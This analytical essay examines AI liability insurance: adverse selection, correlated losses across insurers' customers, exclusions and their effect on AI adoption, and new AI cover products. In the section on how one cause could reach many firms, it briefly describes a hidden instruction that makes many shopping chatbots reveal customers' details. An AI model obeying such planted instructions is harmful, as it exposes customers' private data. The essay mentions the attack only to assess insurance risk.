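Suppose 1,000 shops use chatbots. Half test their chatbot every week and average $200 a year in AI losses, while the other half never test and average $1,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart offers AI cover to all of them for $600, the average. This is poor value for the careful shops, so many don't buy. The insurer is left with mostly careless customers, so it raises the price, and more of the careful ones leave. This is adverse selection, the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy the most insurance. Losses rise further if a careful shop buys cover and then stops testing because it is insured, which is called moral hazard.

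Adverse selection is a bigger problem for separate AI policies than for silent cover. A shop buys general liability insurance because customers might slip on its floor or because its landlord requires it. It can't drop the AI part to save money, so careful shops stay insured. Adverse selection is therefore a good explanation for why insurers are reluctant to sell AI cover as an optional extra, but a weaker one for why they remove it from a policy that nearly every business buys.

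Insurers find it harder to inspect a customer's AI than its computer security, according to Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine in a contribution to the report by Jia and colleagues. They can often assess security from outside a company using public data, but AI mostly operates inside it. Models also change, so it is hard to know when to assess them. The shop's chatbot might pass a test in January and then give different answers after its developer updates the model in March.

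Frank Schmid, chief technology officer of the reinsurer Gen Re, suggests in the same report that insurers could evaluate AI applications by how well they predict, without understanding how they work. That seems practical for software that screens mortgage applicants, since an insurer can compare the software's decisions with whether borrowers repaid. It is much harder for a chatbot that answers questions about anything.

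The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members in mid-2025 and received 144 responses, 94 percent of them from underwriters. Many respondents found the questions difficult because insurers are "remote to insureds' use of AI", gather little information about it and have few claims to learn from.

Even so, they weren't especially worried. The association multiplied a score out of five for how plausible a loss was by another for how large it might be, giving a maximum of 25:

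- Wrong professional advice from AI scored 10.7, which the association classed as "moderate".
- A computer breakdown caused by AI scored 9.8, also "moderate".
- A self-driving car that injures a passenger scored 8.2, or "low".
- A recall of products that AI had designed or made scored 4.6, or "minimal".

Only 18 percent of all responses described customers' safeguards as inadequate. Allen quotes the survey on the shortage of data but leaves out this figure, which doesn't fit well with the view that insurers are withdrawing from AI cover.

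The survey is still weak evidence that the risk is small. Between six and 19 people answered for each of these four scenarios. Underwriters who can't see how customers use AI are also poorly placed to vouch for those customers' safeguards. In 86 percent of responses, underwriters predicted that AI use would grow within two to three years. The research organisation GovAI argues in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that AI agents' capabilities appear to be outpacing their reliability. If so, an opinion from mid-2025 may already be out of date. Most importantly, the association asked how much a single loss might cost, so an underwriter could sensibly answer "not much" and still fear 10,000 such losses at once.

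### The arithmetic of accumulation

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 business customers, each with a 1 percent chance every year of an AI loss costing $1 million. The insurer can expect 100 losses a year, costing $100 million, so it needs $10,000 from each customer to cover them. How safe this business is depends on whether the losses happen separately or together.

Actuaries measure this with the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical year falls from the average. If there are *n* customers, and each has a probability *p* of losing an amount *L*, the formula is:

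standard deviation = *L* × √( *np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] )

*r* is the correlation between any two customers' losses. It is 0 if one customer's loss makes another's no more or less likely, and 1 if the two always happen together. The first part, *np*(1 − *p*), is the variation there would be if every loss were independent. The part in square brackets accounts for correlation. It grows with the number of customers because each customer's loss might coincide with those of all the others, of whom there are 9,999 here.

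| Correlation (*r*) | Expected yearly loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent losses) | $100 million | About $10 million |
| 0.01 | $100 million | About $100 million |
| 1 (everyone fails together) | $100 million | About $1 billion |

If the losses were independent, the insurer would very rarely pay more than about $130 million in a year, and a modest margin on the premium would cover that.

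Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the standard deviation ten times as large. At that correlation, if one customer has a loss, the chance that any other particular customer has one in the same year is about 2 percent instead of 1 percent. An occasional very bad year could produce this correlation. For example, each customer might have a 0.9 percent chance of a loss in 99 years out of 100 and a 10.9 percent chance in the remaining year. That year would cost the insurer about $1.09 billion, eleven times the average.

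If all the customers fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, so a premium of $10,000 per customer would be enough over a very long time. But the bad year could be the first one, so the insurer must have the $10 billion from the start. Suppose its investors want 8 percent a year for putting that money at risk. That would cost $800 million a year, or $80,000 per customer, and raise the premium to $90,000. Hardly any business would pay that to insure against an average loss of $10,000.

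Selling more policies doesn't help either. If losses are independent, when an insurer has ten times as many customers, the standard deviation of its total losses is only about three times as large, so its risk falls relative to the premiums it collects. If the correlation between customers' losses is 0.01, the standard deviation also grows about tenfold, and the insurer gains almost nothing from its size. Reinsurers have the same problem.

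Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon had this in mind when he told the *Financial Times*, as quoted by CSIS, that insurers can't afford an AI provider's mistake that becomes "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Leung and colleagues say the clearest new problem for insurability is the market's concentration in a few foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build. But nobody has a reliable value of *r* for AI. The AIUC report, which Kalinich co-wrote, describes a severe event with direct losses of about $100 billion, and Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* points out that this is a scenario, not a forecast.

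### How one cause could reach many firms

For losses to be correlated, something has to connect them. RAND's researchers, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, looked at how this could happen with AI. The mechanisms that Hinton reports from their study include:

- **Universal attacks.** A criminal finds a trick that works against many AI systems. For example, the same hidden instruction might make thousands of shopping chatbots reveal customers' details.
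- **Dependence on a common model.** Many businesses rely on the same developer or cloud provider, and a failure there reaches all of them.
- **More powerful ordinary attacks.** AI helps criminals write convincing emails, find weaknesses in software and exploit them faster. The victims needn't use AI themselves.
- **Legal shock.** A court or regulator decides that something many businesses already do with AI makes them liable.

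A legal shock can cause losses without any technical fault. Suppose a court ruled that a shop breaks a wiretapping law if its chatbot's supplier keeps a copy of customers' conversations. Every business with such a chatbot could face claims over several years of conversations, whichever model it used. The insurer might have considered each of those years profitable until the ruling.

Gallagher Re also says that an AI failure can spread quickly across industries and countries (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*). An insurer can limit its hurricane exposure by covering fewer houses in Florida, but it can't limit its exposure to an AI model in the same way if it doesn't know which customers use the model. Regulation Tomorrow also warns that insurers have not modelled the risk concentrated around a few developers.

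Work on such models has begun. CyberCube, a company that analyses cyber risk for insurers, published six families of AI events in September 2026, as Hinton mentions. Insurers can use these families as scenarios to test against their policies. To set a price, they would also need to know how likely each event is and how many of their customers it would affect.

### The same model in different hands

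Two businesses that use the same model don't necessarily face the same risk. Suppose an update makes a popular model worse at chemistry. A hardware shop's chatbot may start giving dangerous advice about bleach. A law firm that uses the model to summarise contracts, or a bank that uses it to sort emails, would probably notice nothing. Another hardware shop may have told its chatbot never to discuss mixing products. Even at the first shop, nobody gets hurt unless a customer asks about bleach, believes the answer and acts on it.

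Analysts at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter have made a related argument about cyber insurance. According to Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, they proposed that AI alone doesn't create the kind of single point of failure that usually concerns catastrophe modelers. They expected AI to make cyber losses more frequent and severe, but insurers can charge more to account for that.

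The variety of AI uses also supports one of the insurers' arguments while weakening another. Jia and colleagues count it as an obstacle because insurers like to pool large numbers of similar customers, and AI users differ too much. But insurers also fear accumulation, in which users are so alike that one defect causes losses for many of them at once. These concerns can both be true, since very different businesses may share one underlying model. Still, the more their uses differ, the less likely one defect is to harm them all.

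Differences in how customers use AI offer insurers good protection against a wrong answer, but much less against an outage at a developer, which would affect everyone who relied on the service that day, and little against a legal shock. A failure can also be ruinous without harming every customer. In the example above, the $1.09 billion year came from a failure rate of about one customer in nine.

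Allen cites the CrowdStrike outage as the kind of event to fear. In July 2024, the security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Yet he also says cyber losses differ from AI losses because each firm's own systems limit how much it can lose in a cyber event. These two claims are compatible only if he means the loss to a single firm. CrowdStrike's customers each lost the use of their own computers, but it happened to all of them on the same morning, and their insurers had to deal with the total.

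The outage therefore supports Allen's claim that a shared supplier can cause thousands of losses at once. It also shows that the problem is not unique to AI. Insurers already knew that many of their cyber customers depended on the same software, and they kept selling cyber insurance after the outage. They manage this risk with limits, waiting periods before cover for lost business begins, and exclusions for failures of shared infrastructure such as the power grid.

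Accumulation is also a better argument for some AI exclusions than for others. Outages and attacks mostly cause lost business and stolen data, which fall under cyber insurance. ISO's forms apply to general liability, where an outage would seldom lead to a claim because it seldom injures anyone. General liability insurers have more reason to fear a popular model that gives thousands of people the same dangerous medical advice, or a ruling that exposes many businesses to privacy claims under Coverage B.

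Insurers could protect themselves from those events without excluding every AI loss. In the example with 10,000 customers, a $250,000 sublimit would reduce the insurer's losses in the worst year from $10 billion to $2.5 billion. An insurer could also exclude only failures that originate with a model's developer and affect many businesses at once. Lawyers would argue over where such a failure began, and customers would still have no cover for the largest events. But the hardware shop would still be covered if its own badly configured chatbot caused one customer to be poisoned, which is much more likely than a widespread failure.

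## The argument that losing insurance will slow AI adoption

If the hardware shop's insurer adds CG 40 47 at the next renewal, the shop can switch off its chatbot, keep it and bear the risk, or look for separate AI cover. Gregory Allen predicts in the CSIS paper that the loss of insurance will deter enough businesses from using AI to slow its adoption across the United States. It could plausibly deter some businesses, particularly small firms that sell AI services to large customers. But Allen gives no example of a business that has given up AI for lack of insurance, and adoption figures for the first half of 2026 show no clear sign of a slowdown.

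### From lost cover to slower adoption

Allen starts from the fact that companies often refuse to deal with a supplier that can't prove it has insurance. For example, a builder who wants to work on an office block usually has to show proof of liability cover before the owner lets anyone on site. Allen infers that for "many, perhaps most" businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited, even if it is legal.

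This gives insurers the power to set rules, and Allen argues that they have often used it well. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. Its model safety codes become law when state and local governments adopt them. Insurers encourage this by grading how strictly each community enforces its code and setting prices to match. Car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and its crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades. In both cases insurers kept selling cover while pushing customers to be safer.

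Allen says that with AI, most insurers are "regulating by withdrawal". An insurer could offer to cover the shop's chatbot if the shop tested it every month. If the insurer excludes AI instead, there is no condition the shop can meet to get its cover back. Allen concludes that adoption "will undoubtedly slow" if insurers exclude some or all uses of AI at the next round of renewals. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, also says insurers should require good AI risk management in return for cover, but it doesn't forecast how exclusions will affect adoption.

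Allen is too quick to conclude that customers' demands for insurance effectively prohibit suppliers from using AI. A supplier normally proves its cover with a short certificate that lists its policies and their limits. The certificate typically doesn't list every exclusion, so a builder whose insurer has added the CG 40 47 exclusion can often hand over much the same certificate as last year. The builder would lose the contract only if the project's owner asked about AI.

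Some customers will ask about a company's insurance before they buy. A hospital buying software that drafts discharge notes might insist on an errors and omissions policy without an AI exclusion, and a small software company that couldn't find one would lose the sale. Allen's argument works well for that company but less well for the hardware shop, whose customers don't ask to see its insurance before using its chatbot.

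Businesses also do many things that they can't fully insure. Allen himself notes that only specialist policies cover patent infringement, yet companies without such a policy launch new products all the time. He also reports that OpenAI has at most about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks while facing claims worth billions, and OpenAI still sells AI. It can raise far more money than a shop can, so its example is weak evidence about small firms. The history of cyber insurance is more relevant to them. ISO began removing electronic data losses from general liability policies in the 2000s, when separate cyber policies were still a niche product, and small businesses kept opening websites.

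### The tanker example

Allen's most striking example is the 2012 sanctions on Iran by the United States and its European allies. Oil tankers carry protection and indemnity insurance, which pays for harm the ship does to others, such as through spills, collisions and damage to ports. Nearly all major oil ports require it. The sanctions cut off this insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude, so they could not unload at those ports. Shipowners stopped taking the cargo, and Iran's oil exports fell sharply.

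The example shows that losing insurance can stop a trade when the insurance is compulsory, as it was for tankers, which could not dock without it. Car insurance, another of Allen's examples, is also compulsory in almost every American state. Most uses of AI have no such requirement, and nobody checks the shop's policy before it switches on its chatbot. An exclusion might have a similar effect on AI if states or large customers demanded AI cover, but few seem to do so now.

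Allen may also credit insurance with too much of the fall in Iran's exports. The European Union's ban on buying Iranian oil took full effect on 1 July 2012, the same day as its ban on insuring the shipments, and American sanctions were making it hard for buyers to pay. Japan offers better evidence that insurance mattered. In June 2012 its parliament passed a law promising up to $7.6 billion of government cover per tanker so that Japanese ships could keep carrying Iranian crude. The law would have been pointless if owners had been willing to sail without insurance.

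His second shipping example is harder to interpret. Insurers withdrew war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz on 5 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. But Iran was threatening ships with missiles, drones and mines, so many owners would have stayed away even with full insurance.

### Who pays when the insurer and the vendor both refuse

A business that loses its insurance will usually be prevented by its contract from recovering its losses from the company that supplied the AI. OpenAI's standard business terms, as CSIS quotes them, limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event. Anthropic and other developers have comparable terms. Jia and colleagues also found that developers usually add liability waivers, which leave the risk with the business that deals with the public.

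Suppose the hardware shop pays a vendor with these terms $3,000 a year for its chatbot, and the poisoned customer's claim costs $400,000 including legal fees. Even if the shop proves that the vendor was at fault, it can recover only $3,000. If its insurer has also excluded generative AI, the shop must pay the other $397,000 itself. It may well go out of business, and the customer might then not receive the full amount.

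Copyright is the main exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to indemnify business customers against intellectual property claims, usually on conditions such as leaving the vendor's filters switched on. If an image generator produced an advertisement that looked too much like a photographer's work, the vendor might pay the legal fees and damages. These indemnities don't cover bodily injury, defamation, job discrimination or regulatory fines, so the 12-month cap still applies to those.

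Large companies often have to accept the same caps because they have only a handful of frontier developers to buy from, but they can absorb a $400,000 loss. Allen is right that the arrangement is hardest on small businesses, which have neither the bargaining power to change the contract nor the money to pay a large claim.

However, the caps bind only the businesses that signed the contract. The poisoned customer could sue the vendor directly, although it might be difficult to prove the vendor was at fault. Allen cites *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case over software that screens job applicants, as a test of suits against a deployer instead of the model's developer. But Workday is the vendor, and the rejected applicant sued it rather than the employers that used its software. The case therefore suggests that the business using the AI won't always be the one sued.

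Software vendors capped their liability in this way long before generative AI, and businesses bought their software anyway. The caps matter to Allen's argument because they remove the obvious substitute for insurance. Vendors could choose to accept more liability, however. Several introduced copyright indemnities in 2023, when lawsuits over training data were making customers nervous. If they started to lose many sales because of AI exclusions, they would have a similar reason to accept liability for other kinds of harm.

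### Allen's recommendations and who paid for the research

Allen wants government to help bring insurers back into the market. His four recommendations are:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology should run a database of AI incidents, which would help insurers estimate how often losses happen and how much they cost.
- State insurance commissioners and federal agencies should form a working group to recommend how broad AI exclusions ought to be.
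- Congress should prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, which would address the maximum possible loss and insurers' reluctance to offer high limits.
- Governments should license independent verification organisations to check AI systems against agreed standards, which would reduce the information asymmetry between insurers and their customers.

Allen says that all four measures address the failures identified by Berliner's criteria, but when he matches measures to failures, he leaves out the working group. The group would deal with the wording of the exclusions but do little about insurers' reasons for writing them.

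The non-profit Fathom developed the verification model that Allen recommends and sponsored his research, as his paper discloses. The sponsorship doesn't make the recommendation wrong, but it is a reason to be more careful with Allen's claim that information asymmetry is the "most fundamental" of the failures, since Fathom's model is meant to repair that failure. Jia and colleagues rated the maximum possible loss as badly as information asymmetry, and verification would do little about it.

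### What insurance buyers say they want

The main evidence of demand for AI insurance is a survey that Jia and colleagues ran in February 2025 for the Geneva Association. The respondents were 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90 percent wanted cover for generative AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for their insurance to get it.

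Allen cites these figures to show that the demand is real and that the availability of insurance therefore has major implications for adoption. The first claim is reasonable, but the survey can't support the second. It only included businesses that already used generative AI, so it left out any company that had decided against AI because it couldn't get insurance.

Jia and colleagues call the willingness to pay "surprisingly high" and advise interpreting it with caution. Firms can easily agree to a higher premium when they have no policy to read and no bill to pay. A firm that spends $200,000 a year on insurance would be agreeing to another $20,000 without knowing the policy's limit or exclusions.

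Answers also varied widely by country and company size. Carrier Management reports that more than 70 percent of Chinese respondents would pay 10 to 20 percent more, compared with about 35 percent of Americans, although more than a quarter of Americans would accept an even larger increase. Fewer than 40 percent of firms with up to 20 staff would pay at least 10 percent more. These firms were the least willing to pay for cover, although a large uninsured claim is most likely to ruin them.

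More than 60 percent of medium and large firms believed their existing insurance covered generative AI risks. In February 2025 many of them were probably right about at least some of those risks, since silent cover was still common. This is perhaps the survey's best evidence for Allen's argument. If these firms adopted AI partly because they thought they were insured, they might become more cautious when they find out they have lost that cover.

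Losing insurance can't make a business more cautious about AI until the business finds out. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help underwriters price AI, thinks many businesses have lost AI cover without knowing it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). If she is right, the exclusions can't yet be affecting what those businesses do with AI. The more immediate danger is that they take a risk they wouldn't have chosen and discover it only when a claim arrives.

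Companies seem to be buying much less AI insurance than the survey would suggest. Kenneally says most haven't bought AI-specific policies. Snape (2026), in *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*, reports that Neil Kessler, chief executive of the insurance distributor CRC Specialty, thinks it may take real losses to persuade them. Businesses recognise the risk, but their insurance budgets are limited.

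Low sales of AI cover don't prove that businesses are indifferent to insurance, because few suitable products exist and a company that thinks it is already covered has no reason to buy more. But if a business turns down reasonably priced AI cover and keeps using AI, a lack of insurance would not stop it.

### What businesses have done

Allen predicts that adoption will be slower than it would have been with insurance, so he could be right even if adoption keeps rising. A large fall in adoption, or a sudden gap between what businesses planned and what they did, would be good evidence for his view, but neither has appeared so far.

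The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives the best regular figures on how many businesses use AI. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 percent of American businesses said they had used AI in the previous two weeks. Use rose among firms with at least 20 employees and didn't change significantly among smaller ones. In retail, the hardware shop's sector, the figure was around 14 percent.

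The lack of growth among small firms fits Allen's argument, since they can least afford an uninsured claim, but a simpler explanation is that most of the smallest firms see no use for AI. JBizNews reports that nearly 82 percent of firms with fewer than five employees described AI as "not applicable" to their business.

These figures are hard to compare with earlier ones because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, and it now asks about AI in any business function, including marketing and accounts. At the start of 2025, around 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and adoption had reached that level by the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026). Some of the apparent doubling since then must come from the new question. The question changed in the same month that the *Financial Times* reported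 on insurers' plans to exclude AI, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading.

A better test is whether businesses used AI as they had planned. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compares the share of firms that expected to use AI within six months with the share that used it six months later. Adoption at first fell short of expectations, then briefly exceeded them, and has recently been close to them. According to TechInformed, in the last quarter of 2025 just over 20 percent of businesses expected to use AI within six months, and in the second quarter of 2026 just over 21 percent reported using it.

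If exclusions had made many businesses abandon their plans, the second figure should have been lower than the first. This is useful evidence against a sudden shock, but it is early evidence. ISO's general liability forms had only been in effect since January, so many firms hadn't yet had a renewal at which their insurer could add an exclusion. Some firms may also have given up AI while others adopted it faster than planned, leaving the total unchanged.

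Other surveys give very different levels of adoption. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026) and found that around 70 percent of firms actively used AI, though the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. CMS's *AI's Inflection Point* (2026) reports a finding by the broker Gallagher that the share of organisations putting AI into operation rose from 45 percent in 2025 to 63 percent in 2026. These surveys count different firms and different kinds of use, so their levels aren't comparable, but none suggests that adoption is falling.

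Gallagher also surveyed insurance professionals. According to Carrier Management, one in five said a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the past year, and just over half of those clients had insurance for it. So a substantial minority seem to have been uninsured while AI adoption was rising.

Whether losing insurance slows AI adoption may depend more on what businesses use AI for than on how many use it. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, studied about 117,000 American businesses' answers to the Census Bureau's survey. Among those whose workers used generative AI, 85 percent used it for writing or editing and about half used it to search for information or technical help. An employee who uses AI to edit an email is unlikely to injure anyone. Most businesses could keep using AI in these ways without insurance and hardly notice the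 difference.

Exclusions will probably have more effect on uses that can seriously harm other people, such as answering customers' safety questions or planning work on a building site. The hardware shop might remove its public chatbot but keep using AI to reorder stock. It would still count as an AI user in surveys, so an effect of the kind Allen predicts could occur without showing up in the overall adoption figures.

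### Why businesses say they hold back

No survey seems to rank insurance among the barriers to using AI. Jia and colleagues asked their 600 insurance buyers about obstacles, and the most common answers were a shortage of skilled staff (36.5 percent) and problems with data (34.2 percent). Insurance was not a listed option, although respondents could choose "other".

Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, does not offer insurance as a reason either. Its closest option is a lack of clarity about the legal consequences of using AI. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the AI Council at BCCI, reports that in 2025, 53.61 percent of firms that had considered AI but didn't use it gave this reason. A lack of expertise was more common, at 70.31 percent, and 52.72 percent cited data protection and privacy.

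These percentages cover only the firms that had considered AI and decided against it, which made up 11.1 percent of all firms in scope. The legal concern therefore applied to about 6 percent of the total. Some of these firms might have gone ahead if an insurer had promised to pay for any lawsuits. Others were probably unsure whether the law allowed what they wanted to do, and insurance wouldn't have resolved that.

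Legal uncertainty also hasn't prevented rapid growth in AI use. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports that 8.1 percent of firms with at least 10 employees used AI in 2023 and 20 percent did in 2025, although a slightly wider definition of AI accounts for part of the increase.

Lack of insurance could still be a barrier. Respondents couldn't choose it if a survey didn't list it, and most of these surveys took place before insurers could use ISO's exclusions. But the evidence suggests that a shortage of people who know how to use AI is currently a bigger obstacle for most firms, and even full cover for AI losses wouldn't fix that.

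### China's technology insurance

Allen contrasts American exclusions with Chinese policy. On 2 March 2026, four Chinese government bodies issued 20 guidelines on technology insurance. The guidelines name AI as a priority, along with sectors such as computer chips, quantum technology and nuclear fusion. They call for a national system of risk reserves, with pilot schemes in the regions around Beijing and Shanghai and in the Pearl River Delta. According to CSIS, premiums for technology insurance grew by roughly 44 percent in 2025, compared with about 7.4 percent for the whole insurance industry.

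The 44 percent growth can't be a result of the guidelines, which came out the following year. The figure also covers technology insurance in general, with no separate number for AI, so the increase could have come mostly from chip factories or biotechnology companies. Even a large rise in AI premiums wouldn't show that insurance had caused more businesses to use AI, because businesses that use more AI may buy more insurance.

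A Chinese shop may not have better protection than an American one either. The state-controlled insurer PICC has piloted generative AI cover for claims over intellectual property, the use of people's likenesses and damage to reputations. That would not cover a claim from a customer who had inhaled chlorine gas. Allen acknowledges that Chinese insurers face fewer lawsuits, which makes liability cover easier to offer but also means that businesses need it less.

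The survey by Jia and colleagues gives little sign that American businesses were behind in February 2025, when 68 percent of American respondents and 66 percent of Chinese respondents found generative AI very useful in their daily work. China's guidelines are good evidence that its government thinks insurance can speed up the spread of technology. To know whether the government is right, researchers would need to compare adoption in the pilot regions with adoption in similar places outside them.

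### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could test Allen's claim directly by following businesses through an insurance renewal. Some would receive an AI exclusion and others wouldn't. Suppose that 30 percent of firms in each group use AI to deal with customers before the renewal. A year later the figure is 33 percent among firms with an exclusion and 36 percent among the rest. The estimated effect of the exclusion is:

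(33 − 30) − (36 − 30) = −3 percentage points

Exclusions halved the growth of AI use among the firms that received them. AI use still rose in both groups, so anyone who looked only at the total would miss the harm.

Comparing businesses with and without exclusions could be misleading, because insurers may attach exclusions mainly to the customers who use AI most. Differences in state approval dates could help. If one state approved an insurer's exclusion in February and another still hadn't by September, researchers could compare similar customers of that insurer in the two states. They would also have to find out whether each business knew about its exclusion, since a business that didn't know couldn't have responded to it.

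The Census Bureau is well placed to collect the data. It asks each business in its sample to respond every 12 weeks for a year, and most businesses would renew their insurance at some point in that year. It could add questions on whether the insurer had excluded AI and whether the business had dropped or postponed any use of AI as a result. Only about 10 percent of businesses respond to the survey, so researchers would need to check whether the respondents are typical.

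A large broker such as Marsh or Gallagher could run a smaller study sooner by looking up which of its clients have received an exclusion and asking them what they did next.

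## The case that a private market will fill the gap

A hardware shop that loses its AI cover at renewal could replace it if another insurer sold the same cover. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) expect that insurers will sell it, and predict that worries about insuring AI liability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They argue that silent cover already pays for much of this liability, and that affirmative cover will grow from the "tiny bits" available so far, as cyber insurance did.

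They also recommend considering AI liability one category at a time. An insurer may be unable to price a discrimination suit over hiring software but still be willing to cover a claim over a customer who breathed chlorine gas, because insurers have long paid claims for poisoned customers.

The part of Sharkey and Abraham's argument that relies on silent cover has weakened. They had a version of the essay ready by 4 November 2025, two months before ISO's general liability exclusions took effect. Their prediction now depends mainly on the new products.

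### How cyber insurance grew

AIG began selling what is generally considered the first cyber policy in 1997. ISO then changed its general liability form in 2001 so that electronic data no longer counted as tangible property, excluded lost data in 2004, and issued broader data-breach exclusions in 2014. Each change gave businesses another reason to buy a separate cyber policy.

New laws increased demand for cyber insurance. From July 2003, California required companies to tell residents when somebody had stolen their personal data, and by 2018 every other state had a similar law. Companies now had to pay for letters, lawyers and credit monitoring after a breach, and insurers could estimate the cost from the number of records stolen. Even so, American cyber premiums were only around $1 billion a year in the mid-2010s. Ransomware then caused heavy losses, and in 2021 insurers roughly doubled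 their prices, cut limits and demanded better security. The market survived, though whether these changes made customers safer is disputed.

Abraham and Sharkey value cyber insurance at $16.6 billion "in the U.S. alone". That figure looks like the worldwide total, since state regulators put American premiums at a little under $10 billion for 2023. Even the lower figure is large enough to support their point.

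AI insurance has followed a similar order so far. Munich Re sold its first policy on an AI model in 2018 and Armilla launched a liability policy in April 2025, both before ISO's exclusions took effect. But AI has no equivalent of the breach-notification laws, which gave thousands of firms the same modest and predictable cost to insure.

### Cover that pays when a model misses its target

Munich Re's product, aiSure, pays when a model's measured performance falls below an agreed level. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three versions. In the first, a company guarantees the accuracy of the AI it sells, and Munich Re pays if the AI falls short of the guarantee. In the second, a business insures itself against mistakes by AI it has built or bought. The third covers lawsuits, such as a claim that screening software discriminated against job applicants.

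In 2022, Carrier Management described a real contract of the first kind. The software company TWAICE estimates how much life remains in electric car batteries, and Munich Re backs TWAICE's promise that the estimates are accurate. The insurer Mosaic now sells similar cover of up to €15 million with Munich Re. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* lists possible targets, such as valuing a property within 10 percent of its sale price or catching 98 percent of fraudulent transactions.

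Suppose a vendor guarantees an online retailer that its software will stop 98 percent of fraudulent orders. Over a year, criminals place 50,000 orders that would each cost the retailer $400. A simple version of the policy might pay:

payout = (guaranteed rate − actual rate) × number of fraudulent orders × average loss

If the software stops only 96.5 percent, the payout is:

(0.98 − 0.965) × 50,000 × $400 = $300,000

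The vendor owes the retailer this amount, and the insurer reimburses the vendor. The retailer still bears $400,000 for the 1,000 missed orders that the guarantee allowed. If the software stopped only 60 percent, the formula would give $7.6 million, and the insurer would pay up to the policy's limit. According to Emerj, Munich Re's payouts also grow with the size of the shortfall, so customers gain less by exaggerating a failure.

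The insurer can set a price because it has records of the model's predictions and the outcomes. If the model has consistently stopped 98.5 percent of fraud, chance alone would almost never take it below 98 percent over 50,000 orders. The main risk is that the model becomes less accurate, which can happen in two ways, according to slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023). The inputs can change, for instance if the retailer starts selling abroad, or the right answer for a given input can change, as when criminals learn to imitate honest customers.

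The cover is much harder to sell when the software handles few cases. A shop that receives 200 fraudulent orders a year would fall below the 98 percent target if the software missed five of them. Software that stops 98.5 percent on average would miss five or more in about 18 percent of years by chance. Performance insurance therefore suits businesses that make thousands of decisions and can later check whether those decisions were right.

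Performance insurance would do little for the hardware shop. Suppose the chatbot's vendor guaranteed that 99 percent of answers would be correct, and 99.9 percent were. If one of the wrong answers put a customer in hospital, the policy would pay nothing, because the chatbot beat its target. The shop couldn't buy the vendor's version anyway, because the shop hasn't given anyone a guarantee. Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* offers the second version to firms that use purchased AI, but it covers the firm's own financial losses, and the shop needs cover for somebody else's injury.

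### Liability policies for AI

Armilla, AIUC and Testudo sell policies that come closer to covering the shop's loss. All three design the cover and deal with customers, while established insurers put up most of the money for claims.

Armilla's policy covers damages caused when AI fails to perform as intended, according to Coverager's *Armilla launches AI Liability Insurance*. It pays legal costs as well as the liability. In January, Armilla raised its limit to $25 million per organisation, which applies to the total of a customer's claims in the policy period (Armilla, 2026). In a package with the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer, Armilla covers bad output and the actions of AI agents where there has been no cyber event, while Chaucer's policy covers ransomware, data breaches and outages. The two insurers agree in advance how to divide a loss, which should prevent some of the disputes that broad exclusions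 can cause.

AIUC offers up to $50 million in cover for losses that AI agents cause. It audits the agent against its own standard, then prices the cover according to how safe the agent appears. Fortune (2025) gives the examples of a sales agent that exposes customers' personal details and a finance assistant that misquotes tax information. ElevenLabs, which supplies AI voice agents to other businesses, was the first company to buy a policy based on AIUC's audit. The audit makes sense for a vendor with thousands of customers, but a shop with one chatbot would probably get this cover only through its vendor.

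Testudo's policy covers companies whose generative AI harms somebody else. AgentInsured (2026) gives the policy's limit as $9.25 million, and AI Standard of Care as $10 million. Testudo bases its view of the risk on American lawsuits. Its chief executive told Ross (2026) that Testudo can quote a price within an hour from basic facts about the business, the model it uses and how it uses it. That is much quicker than an audit, but a shop that tests its chatbot every week might pay the same as one that never does.

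The best fit for the hardware shop may be a policy for small businesses that HSB, a Munich Re subsidiary, launched in March 2026. AgentInsured reports that it covers bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, almost exactly the cover that ISO's CG 40 47 removes. But five months later, Rosanes found no replacement in the admitted market for the lost cover, so it isn't clear how many shops can get HSB's policy.

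### Clauses in existing policies

A business may not need a new policy if its existing insurer agrees in writing to cover AI losses. Several cyber insurers have done this. Maschke, Nelson and Simek's *AI Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* found cyber insurers surprisingly calm about AI in 2025. Coalition included AI in its standard cyber policy that year, and in December it announced a clause that pays for a company's response to a deepfake. CFC now has explicit AI wording in seven of its product lines.

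In October 2024, AXA XL added a clause to its cyber insurance that covers generative AI problems such as poisoned training data. It designed the clause for businesses developing their own models. The clause would do little for a company that only uses somebody else's chatbot, and far more companies use models than build them.

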